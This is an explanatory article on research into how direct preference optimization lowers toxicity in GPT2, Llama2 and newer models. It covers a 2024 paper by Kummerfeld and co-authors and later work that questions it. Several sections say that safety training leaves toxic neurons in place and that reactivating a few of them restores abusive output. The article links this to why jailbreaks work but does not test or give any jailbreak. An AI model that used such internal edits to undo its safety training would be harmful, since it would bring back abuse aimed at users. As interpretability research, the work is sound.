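# Jonathan Kummerfeld on how DPO reduces toxicity in language models

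## Who Kummerfeld is and what one needs to know about DPO

Jonathan K. Kummerfeld is a researcher at the University of Sydney in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A language model that has learned from web text can write abuse, so developers train it further until it mostly stops. In 2024 Kummerfeld and five co-authors published a paper on whether this safety training removes the model's ability to write abuse or only leaves it unused.

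The answer matters to anyone who relies on such training. If the ability is still in the model, a cleverly built prompt or a small edit to the model might bring it back, which a prompt could not do if the ability were gone. Researchers have repeatedly shown that such attacks ("jailbreaks") work on safety-trained models. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that makes a model favour the preferred of two continuations of a prompt. They argue that the ability stays in the model and that DPO bypasses it.

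Andrew Lee, Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres, Martin Wattenberg, Kummerfeld and Rada Mihalcea wrote *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* together, so its claims are not Kummerfeld's alone. Lee, the corresponding author, was at the University of Michigan, as were Bai, Pres and Mihalcea; Wattenberg was at Harvard. The first version, a preprint from January 2024, covered only GPT2-medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. The team added Llama2-7b, a larger model from Meta, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna. ICML lists the paper as an oral, a format it gives to a small share of accepted papers. Both models are tiny compared with the systems of late 2026, so the result may not hold for those systems.

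### Kummerfeld's career

Kummerfeld studied for his first degree at the University of Sydney from 2006 to 2009. His honours adviser was James Curran, who had also taught his first programming course. He recalls in the university's *Academic On Spotlight* that research with Curran and others there led to seven publications. He then did his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, from 2010 to 2016, with a scholarship from the Monash Foundation.

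At Berkeley he worked with Dan Klein on parsing, which means using a computer to work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "We like running", the word "we" is the subject of "like" and also the understood subject of "running". Most parsers drop the second link, called a trace, because a structure in which each word has one parent is easier to compute. *Parsing with Traces* (Kummerfeld and Klein, 2017) gives an efficient algorithm that keeps such links. It covers 97.3 percent of the sentences in a standard annotated collection of English, while ordinary trees cover 43.9 percent. His dissertation, *Algorithms for Identifying Syntactic Errors and Parsing with Graph Structured Output*, also sorts parsers' mistakes by kind, because the field's usual single score did not show which mistakes remained.

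He moved to the University of Michigan as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016. He gives 2022 as the end of that post in his Sydney profile, but the Monash Foundation gives 2021 in *Dr Jonathan Kummerfeld*. Both pages list him as a visiting scholar at Harvard in 2021 and 2022, so the two posts may have overlapped. His work with Lee and Mihalcea also began at Michigan. *Jonathan K. Kummerfeld*, his page in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, lists joint work with them from 2021 onward on mental health and on empathy in dialogue.

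In 2022 he returned to Sydney as a Senior Lecturer. The Australian Research Council gave him a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) for 2023 to 2025 to work on a system that writes plotting code and revises it as the user makes requests in plain English. CivicGraph's *Generating Plots with Dialogue Based Executable Semantic Parsing* (2026), a copy of the grant record, lists the award as up to $473,129. He is still at Sydney, and his page *Recruiting*, which he last changed in September 2026, invites applications from doctoral students who would start there in 2027.

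### Inside a transformer

The 2024 paper is about what happens inside a language model. A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. GPT2-medium is a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since around 2018. For every token in the text, it keeps a running vector of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up in a table, and then goes through 24 layers.

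Each layer adds to the stream twice. First the attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Leaving out bias terms and normalisation, layer $\ell$ computes

$$x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} = x^{\ell} + \text{Att}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}}).$$

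(The paper's formula omits the attention output from the running sum, which looks like a slip, since GPT2 does add it.) After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This score is large when the two vectors point the same way, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

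Most of the paper's argument concerns the MLP blocks. One can write the output of a block as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input:

$$\text{MLP}^{\ell}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{4096} m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i).$$

Every term in the sum is one MLP neuron. Its input part is the key vector $k_i$, and its output part is the value vector $v_i$. The neuron's activation, $m_i$, depends on how well the stream matches the key. Lee and colleagues report that GPT2-medium has 24 layers with 4,096 value vectors each, which makes 98,304 neurons in all.

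The function $\sigma$ in GPT2 is the GeLU. It passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged and maps negative ones to values between about −0.17 and zero. A match of 3 between stream and key gives an activation of about 3.0, and a match of −0.5 gives about −0.15. So a neuron that one would call "off" usually still adds a little of its value vector to the stream, with the sign reversed. The paper's account of how DPO works in GPT2 depends on this.

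What does a neuron do to the output? Lee and colleagues borrow their method here from Mor Geva and three co-authors, who published it in 2022. When a neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream, the probability of a token $w$ with embedding $e_w$ becomes

$$p(w \mid x + m_i v_i) \propto \exp(e_w \cdot x)\,\exp(m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i).$$

The first factor does not depend on the neuron. The second is the neuron's contribution, which raises the token's chances when $m_i\, e_w \cdot v_i$ is positive and lowers them when it is negative. For example, if $e_w \cdot v_i$ is 0.5 and the activation $m_i$ is 3, the second factor is $e^{1.5}$, so the token becomes about 4.5 times as likely relative to a token the value vector doesn't affect. With an activation of −0.15, it becomes about 7 percent less likely on the same comparison.

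$e_w \cdot v_i$ does not depend on the prompt, so one can compute it once for the whole vocabulary, sort the tokens by it, and see which words the neuron promotes whenever it is active. For neuron 771 in layer 12 of GPT2-medium, the top tokens include "delusional", "hypocritical", "arrogant" and "nonsense". A toxic neuron is one whose value vector makes toxic words more likely, and that value vector is called a toxic vector in the paper.

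Such a list treats the value vector as if it went straight to the output, but when a neuron is in the middle of the model, many later layers take its contribution as part of their input. The list is therefore good evidence of the direction in which the neuron pushes the output directly, but weaker evidence of its total effect on what the model writes.

A researcher can tell whether training removed an ability or left it unused by comparing the model's weights and activations before and after training. Suppose training stops neuron 771 from promoting insults. If its value vector changed, the list of words it promotes changed too, and the neuron has lost the ability. If the value vector stayed the same, the neuron's activation is now low because either its key vector or the stream that reaches it changed. Anything that drives the activation back up will then bring the insults back.

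Llama2 needs one amendment. Its feed-forward blocks are gated linear units, in which the activation is a product of two numbers instead of the output of one function:

$$m_i = \sigma(a_i \cdot x)\,(b_i \cdot x).$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are two separate input vectors for the same neuron, and the first factor is the gate. When the gate is near zero, the neuron contributes almost nothing, even when the second factor is large. The value vectors work as they do in GPT2, and one can read them as lists of words in the same way.

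### The DPO loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a model on human preferences in two stages. They first collected judgements about which of two answers was better and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs of answers.

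Each training example has a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$. In the 2024 paper the preferred continuation is the non-toxic one. The method also keeps a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, next to the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. For one such example the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P}{N}\right), \qquad P = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)}, \quad N = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}.$$

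$P$ is the preferred continuation's current probability divided by its probability before training, and $N$ is the same ratio for the rejected continuation. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, though the paper also uses $\sigma$ for the activation function in the MLP block. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all the pairs.

At the start the two models are identical, so $P$ and $N$ are both 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. Suppose that after some training the preferred continuation is twice as likely as under the original model and the rejected one half as likely. Then $P/N$ is 4, and its logarithm is 1.386. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, and multiplying by it gives 0.139. $\sigma(0.139)$ is 0.535, so the loss is about 0.626.

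That drop is modest for what sounds like a big change in behaviour. To halve the loss at this $\beta$, the ratio of $P$ to $N$ has to reach about 6,700. Small changes per token can produce a ratio this large because the probability of a continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In a continuation of twenty tokens, making each token about 3.5 percent more likely doubles the probability of the whole. If every token of a twenty-token preferred continuation becomes 25 percent more likely and every token of an equally long rejected one becomes 20 percent less likely, the ratio passes 6,700. So the loss can fall a lot without a drastic change in any single prediction.

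The smaller the constant $\beta$, the further the model has to move to reach a given loss. In the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues, $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. With $\beta$ at 1 instead of 0.1, the same fourfold ratio would already bring the loss down to 0.223, leaving much less to gain from moving further.

The loss depends only on the ratio of $P$ to $N$. A model that made the preferred continuation half as likely as before and the rejected one an eighth as likely would also have a loss of 0.626. DPO therefore rewards a gap between the two continuations and does not require the preferred one to become more likely.

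The loss also contains no term for neurons, value vectors or activations. Suppose one model had its toxic value vectors erased, while another kept them all but almost never activated them. If both models gave the same probabilities to the continuations in the training pairs, their losses would be equal, so we can't tell from the training curve which kind of model DPO has produced.

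## The case that DPO bypasses toxicity

To test whether DPO removed the model's ability to write abuse, researchers first have to find that ability in the model. Lee and colleagues start with a toxicity probe, a linear classifier that uses the model's internal vectors to separate toxic from harmless text. They ran 561,808 labelled comments from the Jigsaw toxic comment dataset through GPT2-medium and averaged the last layer's residual stream over the tokens of each comment. The probe is a vector $W$ of 1,024 numbers. The larger its dot product with that average, the more likely the comment is toxic.

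The team trained the probe on 90 percent of the comments, and it classified 94 percent of the rest correctly. High accuracy can be misleading if most comments are harmless, because a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would also score well. But the team uses $W$ mainly as a direction in the rest of the argument. For that purpose, the words it promotes are better evidence, and five of the six top tokens the team lists are obscenities.

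They then compared $W$ with all 98,304 value vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. They kept the closest 128, or 0.13 percent, and report similar results with other cut-offs. The neurons promote different words. Neuron 770 in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", while neuron 255 in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

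The team stacked the 128 vectors into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to find what the vectors have in common. SVD gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. The first direction promotes insults and swear words, and the second promotes sexual terms. The third promotes "girlfriends" and words for women's bodies, which the team attributes to the dataset and the model. The probe's measure of toxicity therefore includes some words that are not abusive in themselves, and training a model away from it may also suppress harmless uses of those words.

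### Subtracting a toxic direction

A list of words does not show that a vector matters when the model writes. Lee and colleagues tested this by subtracting one vector at a time from the residual stream at the last layer during generation:

$$x^{L-1} \leftarrow x^{L-1} - \alpha W.$$

Here $W$ is the probe, a toxic value vector, or an SVD direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompts were 1,199 sentence openings that draw extremely toxic continuations from language models, taken from the "challenge" part of RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection. Perspective API automatically scored the results.

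GPT2's toxicity score was 0.453 without any intervention. Subtracting the probe lowered it to 0.245, subtracting the top SVD direction lowered it to 0.268, and subtracting only the value vector of neuron 770 lowered it to 0.305. GPT2's top prediction for the next word after "You are such a piece of" is an expletive, but it becomes "work" when that one value vector is subtracted.

Ruining a model can also make it less toxic, so the team measured perplexity on Wikipedia text as well. To make the methods comparable, they chose $\alpha$ so that perplexity roughly matched the DPO model's. F1, which measures the overlap between the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and the real one, hardly changed.

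The experiment is good evidence that these directions control toxic wording at the output, but weaker evidence about the neurons. The subtraction applies whether or not the neuron was active, and subtracting any vector that scores highly against swear words just before the output would make those words less likely.

### Training on pairs

Lee and colleagues built the training pairs by using Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred continuation was the text GPT2 produces when it always picks the most likely token. They generated the rejected continuation with PPLM, a 2019 method that steers a model with a classifier. They used the probe $W$ again as the classifier, so at each token PPLM shifted the model's activations in the direction that raised the probe's estimate that the text was toxic.

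This gave 24,576 pairs. Training stopped after about 6,700 of them, when the loss on held-out pairs was no longer improving. The table shows the results next to those of the subtractions for GPT2 and Llama2-7b.

| Change to the model | GPT2 toxicity | GPT2 perplexity | Llama2 toxicity | Llama2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.70 | 0.359 | 6.10 |
| Subtract the probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.256 | 6.52 |
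| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.171 | 6.52 |
| Subtract the top SVD direction | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.246 | 6.50 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.138 | 6.59 |

DPO reduced toxicity more than any of the subtractions did at about the same perplexity. It cut GPT2's toxicity by 54 percent and raised perplexity by about 8 percent. In Llama2, it also lowered F1 from 0.227 to 0.194, while the subtractions left F1 at about 0.225.

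The experiment is somewhat circular because it uses one probe both to find the toxic neurons and to generate the toxic examples. The rejected texts are toxic in the sense that the probe measures, so we should expect DPO to move the model away from the probe's direction. Training on abuse written by people might move it in a different direction. However, the test prompts and the scorer did not come from the probe, so the drop in toxicity is not an artefact of the probe.

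In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) reproduced the drop. They trained GPT2-medium with DPO on the pairs that Lee and colleagues had released, and its toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.513 to 0.224.

### What changed inside GPT2

To find where in the network a swear word comes from, Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts after which GPT2's next token is one particular swear word. Using the logit lens, they applied the model's output step to the residual stream partway through the network as well as at the end. The word's probability rose most at MLP blocks, and it rose far less after DPO.

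Yet the weights of those blocks had barely changed. Every parameter of the trained model has a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. That figure alone would allow a vector to turn by about eight degrees, but the reported average norm difference is also below 0.00001, though somewhat larger for GPT2's output layer. The toxic neurons' weights barely changed either, so neuron 770 still promotes the same words. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute other parts of the account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, but they also found that value vectors stayed nearly identical in four models.

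After DPO, the most toxic neurons were less active on average over the 20 tokens generated for each of the 1,199 prompts. The neurons' key vectors had hardly changed, so Lee and colleagues looked for the cause in the residual stream.

They describe the change geometrically. Each key vector $k$ has an activation region, the set of streams for which the neuron is positively active:

$$\gamma(k) = \{\, g : \sigma(k \cdot g) > 0 \,\}.$$

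With GPT2's activation function this is simply everything on one side of a plane. The authors then define the offset at layer $\ell$ as the difference between the two models' streams just before the MLP block:

$$\delta^{\ell} = x^{\ell}_{\text{mid, DPO}} - x^{\ell}_{\text{mid, GPT2}}.$$

At layer 19 this difference is similar across prompts, and it moves the stream toward or across the edge of neuron 770's region. Layers 12, 13 and 18 show a similar shift. The authors use "bypassing" to mean that the region that triggers abuse is still there but the stream now tends to fall outside it.

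Kummerfeld and his coauthors expected to find the source of the offset in the value vectors of earlier layers. To their surprise, most of those vectors had shifted in the direction opposite to the offset, and the pattern grew stronger closer to layer 19. These shifts still contribute to the offset because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and an inactive neuron in GPT2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the shift's direction when the two are multiplied.

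The following numbers are invented. Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 that points out of the toxic region, and let a toxic neuron in layer 19 have a match of 2 with the stream, which gives an activation of about 1.95. The layers before it, counting from layer 0, hold 77,824 neurons. Suppose 50,000 of them are inactive with an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by 0.0004 in the direction $-d$. Each neuron's contribution to the stream then changes by

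$$(-0.1)\times(-0.0004\,d) = 0.00004\,d,$$

and the 50,000 together move the stream by $2d$. If every unit of $d$ lowers the toxic neuron's match by 1.25, the match falls from 2 to −0.5 and the activation from 1.95 to about −0.15. The neuron now slightly suppresses the words it used to promote, although its own weights are the same and no other value vector has moved by more than 0.0004.

The backward-looking shift is less strange than it seems, because ordinary gradient descent produces it. A neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to the stream. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream, the gradient with respect to $v_i$ is $m_i g$, so a training step of size $\eta$ changes $v_i$ by $-\eta m_i g$. With the activation held fixed, the neuron's contribution then changes by

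$$m_i\,\Delta v_i = -\eta\, m_i^2\, g.$$

The square of a neuron's activation is never negative, so every neuron's contribution moves in the direction that lowers the loss. When the activation is negative, this happens because the value vector moves in the opposite direction.

This mechanism depends on the activation function. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, designed the GeLU to weight inputs by their value, whereas the older ReLU sets all negative inputs to zero. An inactive ReLU neuron would therefore add nothing to the residual stream however its value vector changed, and its value vector would receive no gradient. DPO could not have built the offset this way in a ReLU model.

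Lee and colleagues argue that spreading the offset over so many neurons lets the model keep its general language ability, because no single weight has to change much. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found a compatible pattern in a smaller GPT2, where DPO's changes to the internal vectors on a sample toxic text were slight and spread over many tokens and layers. Still, comparing directions shows only that the value vectors push the right way, not how much of the offset comes from them rather than from, say, the attention heads.

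### Llama2 and its gates

Llama2-7b behaves differently, though its weights also stay above 0.99 in cosine similarity and its toxic neurons also remain. Lee and colleagues did not find the pattern of earlier value vectors that together push the residual stream out of toxic regions.

After DPO, both the gate and the second factor in the activation were lower on average for Llama2's most toxic neurons. Because the two are multiplied, moderate drops in both produce a larger drop in the activation, which falls to a quarter if each factor halves. The authors describe these neurons as "turned off", which slightly overstates the change because their activation was reduced, not eliminated.

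The explanation for Llama2 is less complete than the one for GPT2. The gate and the second factor both depend on the stream and the input vectors. The input vectors have hardly changed, so something must have altered the stream or its fit with them, but the paper does not trace the cause. The toxic neurons are also harder to interpret in Llama2. The probe's top tokens include "face" and the Dutch word "onderwerp" ("subject") as well as obscenities.

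So DPO does not reduce toxicity through a single mechanism, even across two models. A weaker finding holds for both: the toxic neurons remain after training but are less active. Because both models are small and old, we cannot infer from them which mechanism a current system would use, or whether it would use either.

### Bringing the toxicity back

To check that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues reactivated a handful of the retained toxic neurons in the DPO-trained GPT2, without retraining it. Toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before DPO (0.453).

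Perplexity, however, stayed at 23.30 instead of returning to the original 21.7. The intervention thus restored the toxic output but left DPO's other changes in place. That makes the result more striking in one way, since a few neurons were enough to overcome those changes.

The reversal was only partial in Llama2. Two versions of the test raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217 and 0.244, compared with 0.359 before DPO, which undid about 36 and 48 percent of the drop. The abstract's phrase "reverting them back to their toxic behavior" refers to both models, but it fits GPT2 much better than Llama2.

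The test shows that DPO did not erase these neurons' capacity to produce abuse, and for GPT2 this is hard to dispute. But the test does not show that quieting them made the model less toxic, because neurons that can produce toxic text when activated were not necessarily the source of the model's earlier toxicity. To find out how much of DPO's effect comes from quieting the toxic neurons, researchers have to quiet them alone and measure how far toxicity falls, as later work did.

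### Why the changes are so small

Lee and colleagues conjecture that the changes are small and spread out because of the KL term, a penalty on departure from the original model that is common in training on human preferences. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old ones:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid w)}\right].$$

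In DPO, the KL penalty enters the loss only through $\beta$. Kummerfeld and his coauthors contrast their result with a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks and found localized "wrappers" in late layers. Fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty, which may leave it free to make large changes in one place.

The idea is plausible, but the penalty applies to outputs, not weights, and two models with quite different weights can give nearly the same probabilities. Kummerfeld and his coauthors did not train a version without the penalty, so the conjecture is untested in their setting.

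Later experiments count against the simple form of the conjecture. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with and without a KL term. With the term, 69.8 percent of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8 percent without it. It mattered more whether the training text resembled what the model would already write. DPO left 81.4 percent of the weights unchanged in a model that had first trained on similar text, but only 7.7 percent in one that had not. The preferred continuations in the 2024 experiment were GPT2's own output, so at least that side of the data was very close to what the model would already write. However, these figures only measure how many weights changed, and the conjecture is also about how far they moved.

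Removing the explicit KL penalty may not remove the restraint either. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning on a model's own fresh output keeps each update close to the current model even without that penalty. Their proof does not cover DPO, which trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. But they also found the main structure of the weight matrices almost intact in two Llama-3 models, one trained with DPO and the other with SimPO, a related method without a reference model.

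A more mundane explanation for the small weight changes is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies it as the main factor in how many weights visibly change, since a common number format rounds very small updates away. Lee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 and four pairs per step, so 6,700 pairs took about 1,700 steps. Their optimizer moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. Even if every step had been in the same direction, a typical weight would have moved by only about 0.002, with or without a KL term.

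## How much the toxic neurons explain, and what follows for safety training

In a paper at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing, Yushi Yang, Filip Sondej, Harry Mayne, Andrew Lee and Adam Mahdi measured how much of the drop in toxicity comes from quieting the toxic neurons. They concluded that the explanation in the 2024 paper, on which Lee was the first author, is incomplete.

### Quieting only the toxic neurons

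The team trained GPT2-medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B with DPO on the pairs from the 2024 paper. Then, in each original model, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This technique, called activation patching, replaces chosen activations in one model with those from another to measure their effect. If DPO works by lowering the toxic neurons' activations, the patched model should produce about as little toxic text as the DPO model.

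They chose the toxic neurons in two ways. One set holds the 256 neurons whose value vectors lie closest to a toxicity probe. The other, smaller set holds neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten they promote most. GPT-4o judged which words were toxic. They used the same 1,199 prompts as in 2024 but scored toxicity with Detoxify, an open classifier, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

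| | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Number of neurons that promote toxic words | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Their share of DPO's effect | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Share of the 256 neurons closest to the probe | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline range of 2.5 to 24 percent comes from the 256 neurons. The neurons that promote toxic words account for 2 percent or less of the drop in toxicity in the three newer models. The 2024 explanation is most detailed for GPT2 and fits that model best, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the drop there.

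A different set-up gave a similar figure for GPT2. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, used the DPO model from the 2024 paper and scored its output with Perspective API. Patching 128 toxic neurons lowered toxicity from 0.453 to 0.404, which is 20 percent of the drop that DPO achieved by lowering it to 0.208.

They also tried a stronger intervention than DPO, setting all 128 activations to zero, but toxicity fell only to 0.409. Only 36 of the neurons had a positive activation on average. The others were slightly negative, so they were already suppressing toxic words a little, and zeroing them removed that effect. Zeroing only the 36 worked better, but still left toxicity at 0.398. GPT2 writes nearly as much abuse without these neurons as with them, so its ability to write abuse doesn't depend mainly on them, although the 2024 paper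 could give that impression.

### Why the workshop version gave 31.8 percent

Yang, Sondej, Mayne and Mahdi reported a higher share in the first version of this research, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024), which they wrote without Lee for a NeurIPS workshop. In the abstract, they attribute 31.8 percent of the reduction to deactivated toxic neurons.

That number is a share of a different quantity. For each neuron in GPT2, the team computed how much less it pushes the residual stream along the probe $W$ after DPO:

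$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}.$$

The 31.8 percent is a share of the sum of these reductions, whereas the 2025 figures are shares of the drop in the toxicity score. It also appears to cover every neuron whose value vector aligns positively with the probe and whose activation fell, which would be thousands. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* applies the same formula to the most toxic neurons alone and gets 4.9 percent.

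The patching figures are better evidence than either because they include the effects of later layers. Patching changes the neuron and then runs the rest of the network, whereas $\Delta_i$ measures only what the neuron writes directly to the residual stream.

### Where the rest of the drop comes from

DPO's small weight changes shift the activations of most neurons a little. The average shift ranges from 0.66 percent in Llama to 16.71 percent in Mistral. After DPO, between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons contribute less to toxicity, and the others contribute more. These opposing changes partly cancel, and the net effect is lower toxicity.

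Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that push less toward toxicity after DPO into four groups, based on whether a neuron's value vector points toward the probe (toxic-aligned) or away from it (anti-toxic) and whether its activation before DPO is positive or negative. The 2024 paper covered only toxic-aligned neurons with positive activations, which promote toxic words less after DPO. An anti-toxic neuron with a negative activation also adds toxicity, because the minus sign reverses its value vector, so it adds less as its activation rises toward zero. Toxicity also falls when the negative activations of toxic-aligned neurons become more negative and when the positive activations of anti-toxic neurons increase.

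The team patched the groups one after another. These are the resulting shares of DPO's effect, worked out from the paper's toxicity scores:

| Neurons patched | GPT2-medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus toxic-aligned, negative | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus anti-toxic, positive | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

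Together, the neuron groups reproduce DPO's effect, and in two models they exceed it. They can exceed it because they leave out the neurons that DPO shifted toward higher toxicity. When the team patched only those neurons, toxicity rose in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT2.

This test is less impressive than it looks, because the team chose the neurons by their outcome. They took the half of the network that had moved away from toxicity, patched it in, and found less toxicity. The paper also presents it as a finding that toxic-aligned neurons in these groups become less active and anti-toxic ones more active. But that follows from how the groups are defined. Since the value vectors hardly change,

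$$\Delta_i \approx \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}}\right)\, v_i \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert},$$

and for a toxic-aligned neuron this can only be positive if the activation fell. For an anti-toxic neuron it can only be positive if the activation rose. Across all neurons, the correlation between the activation shift and the alignment with the probe is at most 0.004 in any of the models. The authors themselves call the shifts "largely random". So the evidence for a change that extends across the network is good, but the evidence that four groups play distinct roles is thin.

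### Imitating DPO by hand

A better test does not use the DPO model at all. The team took each original model, picked the 55 percent of neurons most aligned with the probe within each of the four types, and changed their activations by 1 percent. They made positive activations of toxic-aligned neurons slightly smaller and negative ones slightly more negative, and did the reverse for anti-toxic neurons. Whatever the signs, each edit lowers the push along the probe by

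$$\alpha\,|m_i|\,\left|v_i \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}\right|, \qquad \alpha = 0.01.$$

A 1 percent change is enough because the changes all go in the same direction, while the neurons' original pushes mostly cancel. In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, each pushes by 0.1 at random either toward toxicity or away from it, and the total is typically around 10 in one direction or the other. If every push then shifts by 1 percent away from toxicity, the shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, about as much as the original total.

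With this edit, toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, as low as or lower than with DPO in each case. F1, which measures overlap with real Wikipedia text, was lower than after DPO in all four models (0.196 against 0.221 in Llama). But perplexity stayed close to the original, whereas DPO had raised Llama's from about 7 to about 15. That increase is much larger than the 2024 paper reported for Llama2, so some of the Llama result may reflect damage from DPO.

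The method does not depend on a trained probe. The team then replaced the probe with a cruder direction, the average embedding of five swear words minus that of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome". Editing 60 percent of the neurons along this direction gave toxicity scores between 0.162 and 0.258.

These edits show that many tiny shifts are enough to reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, but not that DPO works the same way. The edits all push away from toxicity, while DPO's own shifts push in both directions and nearly cancel out.

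### Does quieting the toxic neurons cause most of the drop?

Judging by the patching evidence, DPO does not reduce toxicity mainly by quieting toxic neurons, at least not the ones that either paper would single out. The other half of the 2024 claim, that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text, still stands because the toxic neurons survive training.

The exact shares are less trustworthy than the general conclusion, partly because of how the neurons were chosen. Both papers look for neurons that match a probe from the last layer, but toxicity may be represented differently earlier in the network. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained separate probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A neuron in an early layer could therefore strongly affect toxic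 output without resembling the last layer's probe, and the patching test would miss it.

Even at the last layer, one direction may not be enough to capture toxicity. Yang and colleagues used SVD, as in the 2024 paper, to find three toxic directions in GPT2. About 75 percent of the value vectors were toxic-aligned on at least one direction and anti-toxic on another, so whether such a neuron counts as toxic depends on the kind of toxicity being considered.

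Another reason is that the effects are not additive. In Mistral, patching 256 neurons gives 16.5 percent of DPO's effect, yet patching the roughly 71,000 toxic-aligned neurons in the first group gives only 2 percent. In Llama, adding the last group raises the total from 41 to 85 percent, but that group might have contributed much less in a different order. A share from patching measures the effect of quieting some neurons when nothing else has changed. It would help to run the test in reverse, starting from the DPO model, returning only the toxic neurons to their old activations, and measuring how much toxicity comes back. The 2024 reactivation test was similar, but it did not hold the neurons at their old levels, so it doesn't measure this.

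Patching also holds each neuron's activation at an average, so the neuron no longer responds to the prompt. With half the network patched, some of the effect could come from this lack of response. GPT2's F1 did fall from 0.193 to 0.170 with all four groups patched. But patching the other half in the same way made the models more toxic, so activation levels matter too.

### Does the finding explain jailbreaks?

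Lee and colleagues offer their result as a mechanistic explanation of why jailbreaks work. Since the toxic neurons are still there after DPO, some prompts may move the residual stream back to where it activates them. This is a reasonable prediction, but they did not test it. Their experiments changed the model's internals, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input text. The appendices don't include a jailbreak test either.

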